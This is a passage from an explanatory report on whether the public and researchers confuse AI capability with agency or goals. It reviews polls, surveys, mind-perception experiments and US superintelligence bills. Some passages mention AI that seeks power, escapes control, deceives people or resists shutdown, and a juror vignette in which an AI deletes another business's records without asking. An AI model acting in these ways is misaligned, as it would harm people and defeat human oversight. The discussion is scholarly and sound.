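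Even a reliable correlation would have several possible explanations. Learning the arguments may make people worry, but people who already worry are also more likely to read about AI safety. Recruitment may also have contributed, because Field invited fellows of a safety programme, who could be expected to know the terms and take the risk seriously. Including them strengthens the correlation even if reading the literature changes nobody's mind. The sample was also self-selected, and Field acknowledges that people interested in AI safety may have been more willing to reply.

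In Gates's interviews, researchers who had heard of AI alignment were somewhat more likely to accept the argument that highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended. But 30 people who had never heard of alignment also accepted the argument once someone explained it.

The reading test is the best evidence on cause and effect, because a computer assigned the passages at random. Respondents read one of four:

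- Stuart Russell's summary of why AI might pursue the wrong objective
- Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which is mostly about other technologies
- part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a dramatic account of the near future
- a *Wired* article about preventing malicious use of AI, which mentioned neither AGI nor human extinction and served as the comparison

Respondents found Russell's passage the most convincing. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to show that any passage had an effect. Field takes this as a sign that the two worldviews are resistant to change. That seems to conflict with the idea that sceptics mainly lack information, but the test provides only weak evidence. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 per passage, and five minutes of reading is a poor substitute for knowing a literature.

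Some sceptics know the argument well, and explaining the concept again wouldn't settle their objections. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, analyses instrumental convergence mathematically and finds some truth in it, but concludes that it may predict little about an agent whose final goals are unknown, unless the agent has a good chance of near-absolute power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges the inference that agents will pursue power because it would help with many goals.

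### What researchers worry about most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of a much larger group, run in the summer of 2024. It included the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which 3,718 of the 4,260 people in the final dataset answered. Malicious use came first at 11%, followed by misuse at 10%, misinformation at 9% and jobs at 7%. Alignment and control accounted for 4% and existential risk for 3%.

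O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than potential superintelligence. The answers show what researchers worry about most, but the question wasn't about whether AI systems will have goals. A researcher could expect AI systems to have self-preservation drives in 2050 and still worry most about fraud this year. One respondent did discuss AI with its own goals, dismissing a rogue superintelligence like HAL 9000 and fearing instead how people would use much more "stupid" AI for their own benefit.

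Researchers' forecasts give a different impression. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers for predictions, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. According to Field, roughly 40% put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%. The two results are compatible, because a person can give a disaster a 10% chance without naming it as their greatest worry. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the forecasting question for treating researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. The question also covered any human extinction or permanent disempowerment caused by AI developments, which could result from human misuse as well as from a machine's own goals.

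For the larger survey, O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 authors and report a response rate of 7.6%, but that matches the number who started the survey. The responses they analysed came from about 4% of those invited. Researchers may also answer all these surveys differently now, after two more years of rapid progress and with agents on general sale.

### Arguments about AI risk on a podcast

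Surveys like these record which statements people accept, but not the reasoning that connects them. In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) looked for that reasoning in the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, which features long interviews with scientists, technologists and other public figures. Their September 2026 revision covers almost all of the first 493 episodes, from April 2018 to March 2026.

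Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately summarised what each guest had said about AI's risks and effects, then broke it into conclusions and the premises behind them. They labelled every premise as a current fact, a forecast, a cause, a definition or a value judgment, and added premises that the guest had left unspoken. GPT-4.1 compared the two versions and produced the final one. This process yielded 1,943 conclusions. Two doctoral students checked a sample of the output and found no invented claims and one missing conclusion.

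The researchers then made 9,182 pairs, each with one optimistic and one pessimistic chain of reasoning about existential risk. For each pair, the models judged whether one person could hold both conclusions. If not, the models identified the premises that clashed and picked out the "root" disagreements, those that didn't depend on any other.

Causes and forecasts made up about two thirds of the roots but only 39% of the premises. Value judgments made up 11% of the roots and definitions 4%. The low figure for definitions seems to be only weak evidence against the idea that people disagree because they mean different things by "intelligence", since the method could easily miss such a disagreement. If one guest means problem-solving and another means the pursuit of goals, the models might well record a dispute about whether intelligence causes a wish for power.

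The models also grouped the chains by causal argument. Several of these arguments concern the step from intelligence to autonomy or motives.

| Argument | Side | Chains | How it connects intelligence with autonomy or motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned superintelligence eliminates humanity | Pessimistic | 14 | Starts with a system that is very capable and already has goals that conflict with human welfare |
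| Self-improving AI escapes control | Pessimistic | 10 | Systems become more capable and more agentic together, then pursue their own objectives |
| The intelligence gap makes AI uncontrollable | Pessimistic | 6 | Goes from the ability to exploit people to the danger of abuse |
| Hostile AI uprising | Pessimistic | 4 | Autonomous systems turn hostile, as in *The Terminator* |
| AI lacks evolved drives | Optimistic | 6 | Denies the step: the wish to dominate comes from natural selection |
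| Genuine intelligence rules out single-minded goals | Optimistic | 4 | Goes from high intelligence to sound reasoning about ethics |
| Control, not intelligence, determines the risk | Optimistic | 3 | Says that intelligence and autonomy are separable |

The hostile uprising is the clearest example of the mistake that Pinker and LeCun describe, because nothing in the argument explains why the AI would be hostile. It appears in only four of roughly 100 pessimistic chains of argument. The intelligence-gap argument also leaves out a step, since being able to exploit people doesn't give an AI a reason to do it. The most common pessimistic argument does include goals, but assumes them at the start. Four optimistic chains instead infer good motives from intelligence, and that inference needs a separate argument just as much.

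These counts cover podcast guests, who include investors and entrepreneurs as well as AI researchers, so they don't show how common each argument is in the field. The summaries are also condensed, so they may leave out reasons that a guest gave.

One comparison suggests that a dispute between specialists may depend little on whether a machine would want power. On the podcast, LeCun repeated his view that AI need not have a desire to dominate, and added that people have little incentive to build one in. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence, because no software that rewrites itself can stay free of errors forever. That would be a problem even if the machine had no wish to dominate anyone. The models found seven disagreements between the two men's chains, and none involved LeCun's premise about dominance. Their underlying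 disagreements were about whether AI would improve gradually enough for safeguards to keep up, whether well-behaved systems could stop rogue ones, and whether past successes with countermeasures are any guide when a single failure could be final.

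## What opinion polls show about the public

Polls on advanced AI mostly show that Americans are worried about it, which doesn't reveal what they think a superintelligence is or whether they expect it to have goals of its own. The description of AI that respondents read before answering helps clarify this, as does any question about what an AI system would pursue.

### What comes to mind

In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults, "What technology comes to mind when you first think of AI?" (*What do Americans think AI is?*, 2026). Of these, 29% named chatbots, while only 8% named robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Another 7% named images and videos, and 6% named generative AI or language models.

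So most Americans don't think first of a killer robot when they think of AI. But the question was about AI in general, and respondents were asked to name a technology, which favoured products that people use. Someone who thinks first of ChatGPT may still picture the Terminator when a pollster mentions superintelligence.

Films seem to matter more when the subject is danger. In an earlier Pew survey, 57% of adults rated AI's risks to society as high or very high, and Pew asked them to explain why in their own words. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that she was struck by how many of them mentioned the same two films. She suggested that such films had prepared people to fear AI long before chatbots existed, and she couldn't remember a film that portrayed smartphones as sinister.

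Of those who rated the risks high, 27% wrote about the erosion of human abilities and relationships, 17% about loss of control and 11% about misuse. Those who wrote about loss of control make up about 10% of all adults, and some of them may not expect a machine with its own aims. For example, one respondent Yam quoted on control feared that society would be "too slow to regulate and control AI", which is a worry about governments.

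### Whether people expect AI to have its own goals

The oldest poll is also the most relevant to this question. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reports a nationally representative survey of American adults by the research firm Public First, published in May 2024. Only 23% thought trying to create a superintelligence was a good idea, and 44% hadn't known that leading AI labs were trying to create one.

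Public First also asked people how likely various consequences would be if "we succeeded in developing a highly advanced super-intelligent AI" within thirty years. Some 47% thought it likely that the AI would seek power for itself, and 40% that it would actively seek to destroy human civilisation. About 30% thought a radical acceleration of economic growth was likely, and 18% thought the same of an end to war.

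The first two items are about motivation, and the answers fit the claim that the public confuses motivation with intelligence, but they also fit other explanations. Bostrom might well have answered "likely" to the question about power, on the grounds that power helps with most goals. A respondent could have reasoned the same way, expected developers to train the machine badly, or remembered a film. The survey didn't record respondents' reasons. Fewer than half made the prediction about power, although the question described the machine only as advanced and super-intelligent.

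Public First also asked what an AI would have to do "to be as smart as a human", and over 40% of respondents included feeling emotions. Many people evidently use "smart" to mean more than problem-solving, but this answer concerns feelings rather than the pursuit of goals.

Between 31 March and 2 April 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens how likely AI was to "eventually become more intelligent than people", without defining intelligence. One in ten said it already was, and another 44% thought it very or somewhat likely. Only 28% expected AI to be better than professionals at scientific research in ten years, and only 14% expected it to be better at running a business. The word "eventually" may explain much of the gap, since it allows for more than ten years. Some people may also think of intelligence as something other than doing a job well.

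YouGov also asked the same respondents how likely it was that some AI systems would "eventually develop consciousness", and 40% thought that this would probably or definitely happen or already had. Since 54% expected AI to surpass human intelligence or thought it already had, at least 14% must hold that view without positively expecting consciousness, so part of the public already separates the two properties. The poll also found that 45% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", but none of the published questions was about an AI system's own goals.

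*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the subject of agency. University of Wisconsin researchers surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and published the report in June 2026. They found that 41.5% agreed at least somewhat that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", while a third disagreed. Respondents had just read that generative AI "is a tool", which may have encouraged them to agree.

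Only 22.3% of respondents agreed that generative AI systems "can make the right decisions without human supervision". Eom and colleagues take answers like this to mean that Americans see generative AI as having limited agency and constrained autonomy. But someone could also disagree because they think the systems make terrible decisions when unsupervised, which would imply a lot of autonomy. Eom and colleagues also cite doubts about whether the systems can tell truth from falsehood as evidence of limited agency. Telling truth from falsehood is a capability, so they seem to confuse some of the same properties that the public is said to confuse.

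In the same list, 65% agreed that generative AI "should be held responsible for the consequences of its decisions". That figure and the 41.5% add up to 106.5%, so at least about 6.5% of respondents agreed with both statements. Unless they meant that the company should be held responsible, these respondents would hold a system responsible even though they believe it can only do what people tell it.

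Two polls from September 2026 asked about AI acting alone. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 52% of adults were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents harming it. The same poll found 73% at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. This is compatible with the 33% figure, because Quinnipiac made people choose their greater concern. Both polls asked about autonomy and harm, and an agent left running with a bad instruction could cause such harm without an ultimate aim of its own.

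Many polls have no questions about superintelligence or AI's goals. One example is Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers two surveys, of 1,330 adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July. In the summer survey, 39% expected AI's impact on the United States over the next ten years to be negative, and 18% expected it to be positive.

The two surveys are more useful for checking how settled opinions are, because 1,241 people took part in both. The correlation between their spring and summer answers on AI's impact was 0.64, where 1 would mean the earlier answers predicted the later ones perfectly. If views on a fairly simple question shift that much in four months, views on a hypothetical superintelligence are probably even less stable.

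### How a description can produce the opinion it measures

Pollsters avoid technical terms because many respondents won't understand them. Yam told 80,000 Hours that Pew wouldn't use "algorithmic bias" in a question. She considers even a phrase about AI recognising patterns in data risky, because she can imagine her retired aunt wondering what "data" and "patterns" mean. Pew also often offers "not sure" as an answer, so that people without an opinion don't have to make one up. A third of adults chose it when Pew asked whether AI would harm or benefit them personally.

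If pollsters leave "superintelligence" undefined, they can't know what respondents had in mind, but any definition they give partly determines what respondents will have in mind.

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, defined the terms in its poll of 2,000 adults, which ran from 29 September to 5 October 2025. The headline result in the institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) was that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the full report on the poll, includes the descriptions that respondents read.

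| | "Expert-level AI" | "Superhuman AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Main definition | "autonomous AI systems that can independently pursue complex goals" and match skilled human experts | Systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks" |
| Examples | Doing research "without human guidance", carrying out business plans over several years | Making discoveries beyond human researchers, outmanoeuvring human organisations, improving itself |
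| Pursuit of goals | Stated | Not stated |
| What critics warn of | "significant risks" | "extreme risks" |
| Share calling each listed risk a good reason not to develop it | 59% to 64% | 61% to 66% |
| Share who would never develop it, or would wait until it is safe | 57% | 64% |

The pollsters described only the less capable system as an agent, and 64% of respondents called "systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways" a good reason not to develop that system. This result can't show that the public expects AI to have goals, because respondents had just read that such systems pursue them. Respondents were also judging whether the danger would be a good reason to hold back, not whether it was likely, so someone who thinks AI will always be a tool could consistently agree.

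Superhuman AI met more opposition than Expert-level AI, the reverse of what we might expect if the mention of goals caused the fear. But this isn't a fair test, because Superhuman AI was also more capable and came with a stronger warning. Its description also referred back to Expert-level AI, so respondents probably already had autonomous systems in mind.

Few respondents thought that Expert-level AI would quickly lead to Superhuman AI, even though they had read in its description that many researchers think it could follow within months or even weeks.

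Bryson Gillette also found that people who knew more about current AI worried more. Among those with high scores on a sixteen-item quiz, 72% called the harmful pursuit of goals a good reason not to develop Expert-level AI, compared with 56% of those with low scores. Some of this correlation is built into the quiz, because respondents scored higher if they believed that AI can already deceive people and take actions to prevent its own shutdown. That weakens the correlation as evidence that the worry comes from knowledge and not from confusion.

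*Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports the firm's survey of 1,000 registered voters in late September 2026, which used a simpler description than the firm had used a year earlier. The firm told respondents that a superintelligent AI would be smarter than people in almost every respect, such as research, strategy and persuasion. Of the respondents, 58% opposed companies building it, and 61% believed humans would keep little or no control over it.

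This is probably the best polling evidence that people infer agency from capability, because the definition covers only capability and a majority still expected a loss of control. The evidence is indirect, though, because respondents could expect a loss of control without assuming that the machine has agency. They might expect people to come to depend on its advice, or they might take "humans" to mean the general public and expect the company that owns the machine to keep control.

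### How the alternatives change the answer

Poll results depend on the choices offered as well as on how the subject is described. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), by the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. It asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. Another pair of questions offered the same ban on a local data centre but changed the alternative. When the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban, compared with 38% when it was a data centre with mandatory safeguards.

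This may explain why polls seem to disagree about banning superintelligence. In September 2026, according to Common Dreams, Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill to pause advanced AI and permanently prohibit superintelligent programs, and they supported it by 68% to 25%. But only 21% of the AI Policy Institute's respondents chose a ban on systems more powerful than today's when they could choose mandatory safety standards instead. In the 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute, 30% thought that superhuman AI should never be developed. The polls used different samples and proposals, and they also offered respondents different alternatives.

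Support for human control is also weak evidence that people think of AI as an agent, since people want an off switch on a chainsaw too, without thinking it has plans. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, and Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that eight in ten Americans want AI kept under human control.

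### A question that would test the claim

These polls suggest that many Americans expect a highly intelligent machine to seek power or escape control. They don't establish that the public confuses intelligence with agency, because none of the questions separates people who think intelligence itself brings a wish for power from people who expect the same behaviour for another reason.

A survey experiment could test whether people confuse intelligence with agency, using a method that psychologists already apply to judgments about machine minds. Each respondent would read one of four descriptions of an AI system, chosen at random. The system would be either about as capable as an average professional or far more capable than any person, and it would either answer one question at a time or work for months without supervision. Everyone would then answer the same question: "How likely is it that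 this system would try to gain power that nobody asked it to gain?"

If people infer motives from capability, they should give the more capable system higher ratings even when it only answers questions. The ratings should instead depend mainly on whether the system works unsupervised if people are worried about autonomy. With 1,000 people reading each description, chance would rarely produce a gap larger than about 4.5 percentage points between two groups.

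Higher ratings would still not prove a confusion, because some people might have an argument for them. Those who answered "likely" would therefore also choose their main reason:

- Anything that intelligent would want power.
- Power would help it with almost any task.
- Its training might give it goals that nobody intended.
- Another reason, in the respondent's own words.
- Not sure.

Only the first answer treats a wish for power as part of intelligence. The second is Bostrom's argument in brief, and the third is a prediction about how developers train AI.

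## Experiments on how people ascribe minds to machines

Mind perception is psychologists' term for how people ascribe mental capacities, such as planning or feeling pain, to other beings and things. Psychologists' experiments can change one feature of a machine at a time and record which judgments change with it. The published polls mostly don't do this.

### Moving shapes

The best-known early experiment, Heider and Simmel's *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), used a short silent film rather than a machine. In the film, two triangles and a circle move around a rectangle that looks like a room with a door. According to Gordon and Hobbs (2017), the viewers were 114 undergraduate women at Smith College in Massachusetts, in three groups.

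Heider and Simmel asked the 34 women in the first group simply to "write down what happened in the picture". All but one described the shapes as living agents or as people with mental states, according to *Agent tracking*, a paper on how people identify agents.

Many viewers also agreed about the shapes' characters. UC San Diego's *Heider-Simmel Response Explorer*, a teaching page, reports that 97% called the big triangle aggressive or a bully, using words such as "dominating" and "power-loving". It also reports that 47% called the little triangle heroic and 36% called it sly or clever. These percentages each match a whole number of people out of 36, so they probably come from the second group, whose 36 members were told to treat the shapes as people. If so, they are evidence of the character people see in a shape when they are already looking for one.

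People can evidently ascribe a love of power to something with no intelligence. Viewers of this film thought, from the shapes' movement alone, that the big triangle loved power and took advantage of its size, and that its smaller opponent was clever. *When shapes are more than shapes*, a review of later research, describes films of 13 to 23 seconds in which simple shapes act out a much wider range of stories.

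People can describe a triangle as a bully without believing that it is one. *Agent tracking* points out that people interpret movement this way even when they don't think a real agent is present, and "the triangle chased the circle" is also the easiest way to describe what happens. The film shows how readily people use the language of motives, but not whether intelligence alone would prompt them to do so.

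### Agency and experience

Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, tested the common assumption that people judge minds on a single scale, from less mind to more. They used 13 characters, including a fetus, a frog, a chimpanzee, an adult man, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. In each of 2,399 completed surveys, the respondent compared all 78 pairs of characters on one question, such as which was more able to feel pain.

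The researchers then looked for capacities whose ratings rose and fell together from one character to another, and found two groups:

- **Experience** covers hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy.
- **Agency** covers self-control, morality, memory, recognising emotions, planning, communication and thought.

God scored high on agency and low on experience. The two dimensions also correlated with different moral judgments. People tended to think that characters with more agency deserved more punishment for causing a death (a correlation of 0.82, against 0.22 for experience). They tended to say it would be more painful to harm characters with more experience (0.85, against 0.26 for agency).

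The psychologists' "agency" combines capabilities such as memory, thought and communication with self-control, which is closer to steering one's own actions. Someone who gives a machine a high agency score may mean that it is clever, that it has purposes, or both. Ratings of these items were correlated in the survey, but this doesn't show that people confuse them, because the traits largely do vary together across fetuses, frogs, children and adults. Machines are the main exception, and Kismet was the only machine in the survey.

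Desire, which is close to motivation, fell under experience, along with hunger and fear, so respondents seem to have grouped wanting with feeling rather than thinking. This fits Pinker's remark that being smart is not the same as wanting something, although "desire" may have made people think of appetites rather than goals.

Other psychologists dispute the number of dimensions. *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life* (Weisman, Dweck and Markman, 2017) calls the conclusion that people see two core components "premature". It proposes three, which later researchers summarise as body, heart and mind.

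### An assistant called Corion

Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) tried to separate people's ideas about AI minds in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*. They ran three pilot studies with 374 American adults and four experiments with 2,702 more, and registered their hypotheses in advance.

The first two pilots examined what people mean by "autonomy" and "sentience". In the first, 124 people defined autonomy as independence, freedom, decision-making and control, and sentience as feeling, thinking, awareness and consciousness. In the second, 100 people ranked capacities by how well they fitted each word. They associated autonomy with a compact set of capacities that included free will, self-control and changing one's own goals. They associated sentience with a looser set that included emotions, pain and pleasure, but also free will and "human-like intelligence".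 A headline about sentient AI may therefore suggest an intelligent and independent machine to many readers. The third pilot, with 150 people, tested the descriptions for the main experiments.

Those descriptions introduced Corion, a fictional "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarises information. In the autonomous version, Corion can turn itself on at any time. When a cool breeze enters the room, it turns itself on, drops its calculations and decides to read about wind and heat. In the non-autonomous version, it stays off until someone needs a calculation. The sentient Corion feels intense pleasure at the breeze, and the non-sentient one feels nothing. "Autonomy" here includes choosing one's own goals as well as working unsupervised.

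Experiment 1 (254 people) varied only Corion's autonomy and didn't mention sentience, while Experiment 2 (256 people) varied only its sentience and didn't mention autonomy. Experiments 3 (741 people) and 4 (1,451 people) specified both properties, so that Corion was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Experiment 4 also left out the words "autonomy" and "sentience", in case the labels had affected people's answers.

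Participants rated Corion's autonomy, sentience and mind from 0 to 100. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that AIs in general may be harmful and that governments should ban certain advanced AI developments. Effect sizes below are in Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. For Experiments 3 and 4, the paper gives shares of variance in its text, so the *d* values below for those experiments are approximate conversions from its test statistics.

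| Effect of the description | Experiments 1 and 2 (one property mentioned) | Experiment 3 (both specified) | Experiment 4 (both specified, no labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy on perceived autonomy | 3.20 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Sentience on perceived sentience | 2.91 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Sentience on perceived autonomy | 1.64 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Autonomy on perceived sentience | 1.30 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Autonomy on perceived threat | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
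| Sentience on perceived threat | 0.32 | Not significant | Not significant |
| Autonomy on support for bans | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| Sentience on support for bans | 0.30 | −0.15 | Not significant |

#### Why sentience suggested autonomy

Reading that Corion had feelings raised its autonomy rating by about 37 points in Experiment 2, while reading that it was autonomous raised its sentience rating by about 30 points in Experiment 1. The comparison is reasonably fair because each description raised the rating of the property it described by about 63 points. The difference was in the same direction in the later experiments.

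The second pilot suggests a reason. People's idea of sentience already includes free will, while their idea of autonomy is mostly about independence and choice. Pauketat and colleagues add that machines with some autonomy but no feelings, such as robot vacuum cleaners, are familiar, whereas a machine that feels but can't act for itself is hard to imagine.

These effects were much smaller when the description specified both properties. The effect of sentience on perceived autonomy fell from 1.64 to about 0.45, so most of the original effect seems to have come from people filling in what the description left out. The rest is more like confusion, since these participants had read whether Corion could act independently and still rated the sentient version as somewhat more autonomous.

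#### Why autonomy seemed more threatening

The paper's abstract states that autonomy increased perceived threat more than sentience did. This claim is based on Experiments 3 and 4. In Experiments 1 and 2, sentience had a slightly larger effect than autonomy, and each raised the threat rating by about half a point on the seven-point scale.

Pauketat and colleagues suggest that a sentient Corion frightened people in Experiment 2 because they assumed it would also be autonomous. When later descriptions stated whether Corion was autonomous, autonomy still affected how threatening people found it, but sentience had no detectable effect. An exploratory analysis of Experiment 4 supports this explanation. However, Experiment 3 took place after the release of ChatGPT, which may also have changed people's reactions, and autonomy's effect in the largest experiment was only 0.11. It is safer to conclude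 that autonomy had a small, consistent effect on perceived threat and that sentience had an inconsistent one.

Support for bans hardly depended on autonomy. Sentience raised support in one experiment, lowered it in another and made no difference in the last. These results are not very surprising, because the threat and policy questions were about AIs in general, and one fictional office assistant gives people little reason to change their views on those.

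Averaged over all 42 effects in the four experiments, sentience had a larger influence than autonomy (0.90 against 0.70). That average includes ratings of Corion's mind in general, which were nearly interchangeable with ratings of its sentience (correlations of 0.84 to 0.89). The difference doesn't mean that people fear sentient machines more than autonomous ones.

Every version of Corion had the same skills. People who read that it could not act independently rated its autonomy at 12 out of 100 on average, although it could solve problems. They could easily imagine a capable machine without a will of its own when they read a description of one. But Corion's skills were ordinary, and people might find it harder to imagine a machine as passive if it outperformed every human scientist.

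### Ratings of real machines

Real systems differ much more in capability. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), 975 American adults rated 14 AI systems and 12 other things, from a rock to an adult human. Each participant saw 13 of the 26, each with a picture and a two-sentence description. Two questions measured agency by asking how far the entity can "make plans and work towards goals" and how far it can exercise self-control. Leaving out memory and thought brings this measure closer to agency in the sense of steering towards an outcome.

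On a scale from 0 to 100, a rock scored 4 for agency and an adult human 94. The AI systems ranged from 22 for Jennie, a robot puppy, to 39 for Cicero, which plays the negotiation game *Diplomacy*. The AI systems scored lower for experience, from 5 for the Roomba vacuum cleaner to 17 for Jennie. ChatGPT's experience rating did not differ significantly from a rock's.

Participants gave the two highest agency ratings to Cicero and AlphaZero, both strong game-players. They had read that AlphaZero plays better than the best humans. They rated AgentGPT lower, although it was described as carrying out tasks autonomously and achieving complex goals. They rated the Roomba lower still, although they had read that it could clean "without human help". Skill therefore appears to have impressed them more than independence did.

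This suggests that people infer agency from capability, but the evidence has two weaknesses. First, the systems differed in many other ways, and the descriptions of the game-players mentioned strategy and, for Cicero, deception. Second, the respondents may have been right, since these programs do pursue goals within their games. They would be mistaken only if they expected the programs to pursue goals outside the games, and they were not asked about that.

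Ladak and colleagues also cite an experiment by Jacobs and others in which people rated ChatGPT before and after seeing its responses to three short prompts. The agency ratings rose, as we might expect if a display of skill makes a system seem more purposeful. The experience ratings also rose, though a good answer is hardly evidence of pain or pleasure. ChatGPT's conversational style may have affected the ratings as much as its skill did.

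A much smaller experiment shows that descriptions don't always have such strong effects. In *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, Banks and Li (2026) told 46 people that a chatbot companion had either a "deep mind and emotion" or no mind at all, then let them talk to it for 15 minutes. The change in their ratings of its mind did not differ significantly between the two groups. The sample is too small to show that conversation cancels out a description, but the result is a reason not to assume that reactions to Corion would persist after 15 minutes of talking to a real product. Before the conversation, participants had rated AI in general at 4.2 out of 7 for agency and 2.3 for experience.

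### Blaming the machine

If people see AI systems as agents, we might expect them to hold the systems responsible for harm. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 199 American adults who acted as jurors. Each read two of four cases and divided the fault among the victim, the person who used the AI, the company that deployed it and the AI system. In one case, an AI told to fix a restaurant's slow website deleted another business's records without asking.

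Of the 190 participants in the main analysis of blame, 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. Participants then rated the AI systems they used in daily life on the two agency questions from Ladak and colleagues. The published results don't include an average agency rating, but the correlation between agency ratings and blame was only 0.12, with a margin of error that included zero. The correlation between experience ratings and blame was 0.11, and 66% of participants gave the lowest possible rating on both experience questions.

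People can therefore blame a machine without seeing much of a mind in it, at least as these questions measure it. The test was indirect, because people rated everyday AI systems but blamed fictional ones. The circumstances of the case seem to have mattered more. Participants blamed the AI in 37% of their judgments about the deleted records, but in under 10% of those about a weight-loss plan that came with a medical warning.

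Some participants mentioned autonomy in their written explanations. One gave the AI 12% of the fault because it had some "latitude" despite the company's role. Another blamed the AI for deleting the files but added that it could do this only if the company's settings allowed it.

The researchers then told everyone that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked them to divide the blame again. In 73% of the judgments that had blamed the AI, participants moved some of its share to the victim or the user rather than all of it to the company. Much of this shift came from increasing everyone else's share in proportion, but in 27% of these judgments the victim or the user received more than that would explain. Treating a product as an agent can therefore cost other people money, even when the juror doesn't think it has feelings or much self-control.

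### An experiment that varies intelligence

These studies vary autonomy, sentience or mindedness, or compare existing products that differ in many ways at once. None varies a machine's intelligence and measures the goals people ascribe to it. Pauketat and colleagues mention one study that comes closer, in which Stein and others compared reactions to a complex AI and a simple algorithm, but the reaction they report is eeriness. Pauketat and colleagues list intelligence among the capacities future experiments should examine.

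The survey experiment proposed for the polls would fill this gap by varying capability and autonomy separately. The results for Corion help with the details. Participants could read a description like this, with one option from each pair:

> Lumen handles questions about science, business and law. Its work is [about as good as an average professional's / far better than any human expert's]. It [answers one question at a time and does nothing in between / works on projects for months without supervision]. Its customers choose all its tasks.

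The last sentence keeps the source of the goals the same for everyone. The Corion experiments didn't, because the autonomous Corion chose its own goals. The questions should also be about Lumen rather than AI in general.

The table gives invented results for three ways of thinking. Each figure is the percentage of people who expect Lumen to seek power unasked.

| Version of Lumen | Intelligence brings a wish for power | Lack of supervision is the danger | Power is useful to a capable agent |
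|---|---|---|---|
| Average, answers questions | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Superhuman, answers questions | 50 | 20 | 25 |
| Average, works for months | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| Superhuman, works for months | 50 | 50 | 60 |

Only capability matters in the first column of results, and only autonomy matters in the second. The third column follows Bostrom's reasoning that capability matters much more when the system has a project to pursue and the freedom to act. There, greater capability adds 5 points for the version that answers questions and 30 for the one that works for months, a difference of 25. With 1,000 people reading each version, chance would rarely make the two increases differ by more than about six points.

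Two more groups should read only how capable Lumen is, not how it operates. If only the people who aren't told how Lumen operates expect the superhuman version to seek power, they are probably filling a gap in the description, as most people seem to have done when they read only about Corion's feelings. Better information could correct that expectation.

All participants should also rate how independently Lumen can act. If people who have just read that it does nothing between questions still rate the superhuman version as more independent than the average one, they would be inferring autonomy from intelligence despite the description. That would be the most direct evidence of the confusion that an experiment like this could produce.

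## How laws, companies and campaigns use the word superintelligence

Lawmakers also face the hard question of whether a superhuman Lumen that did nothing between questions would count as a superintelligence. In the United States, a Senate bill from 2025 requires autonomy as well as capability, a bill from September 2026 requires only capability, and an executive order from the same month applies the name to all AI.

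### The three legal texts

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) on 29 September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Anyone who develops a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> training operations would have to take part or pay at least $1 million a day.

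Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a much stricter bill on 23 September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that the bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions.

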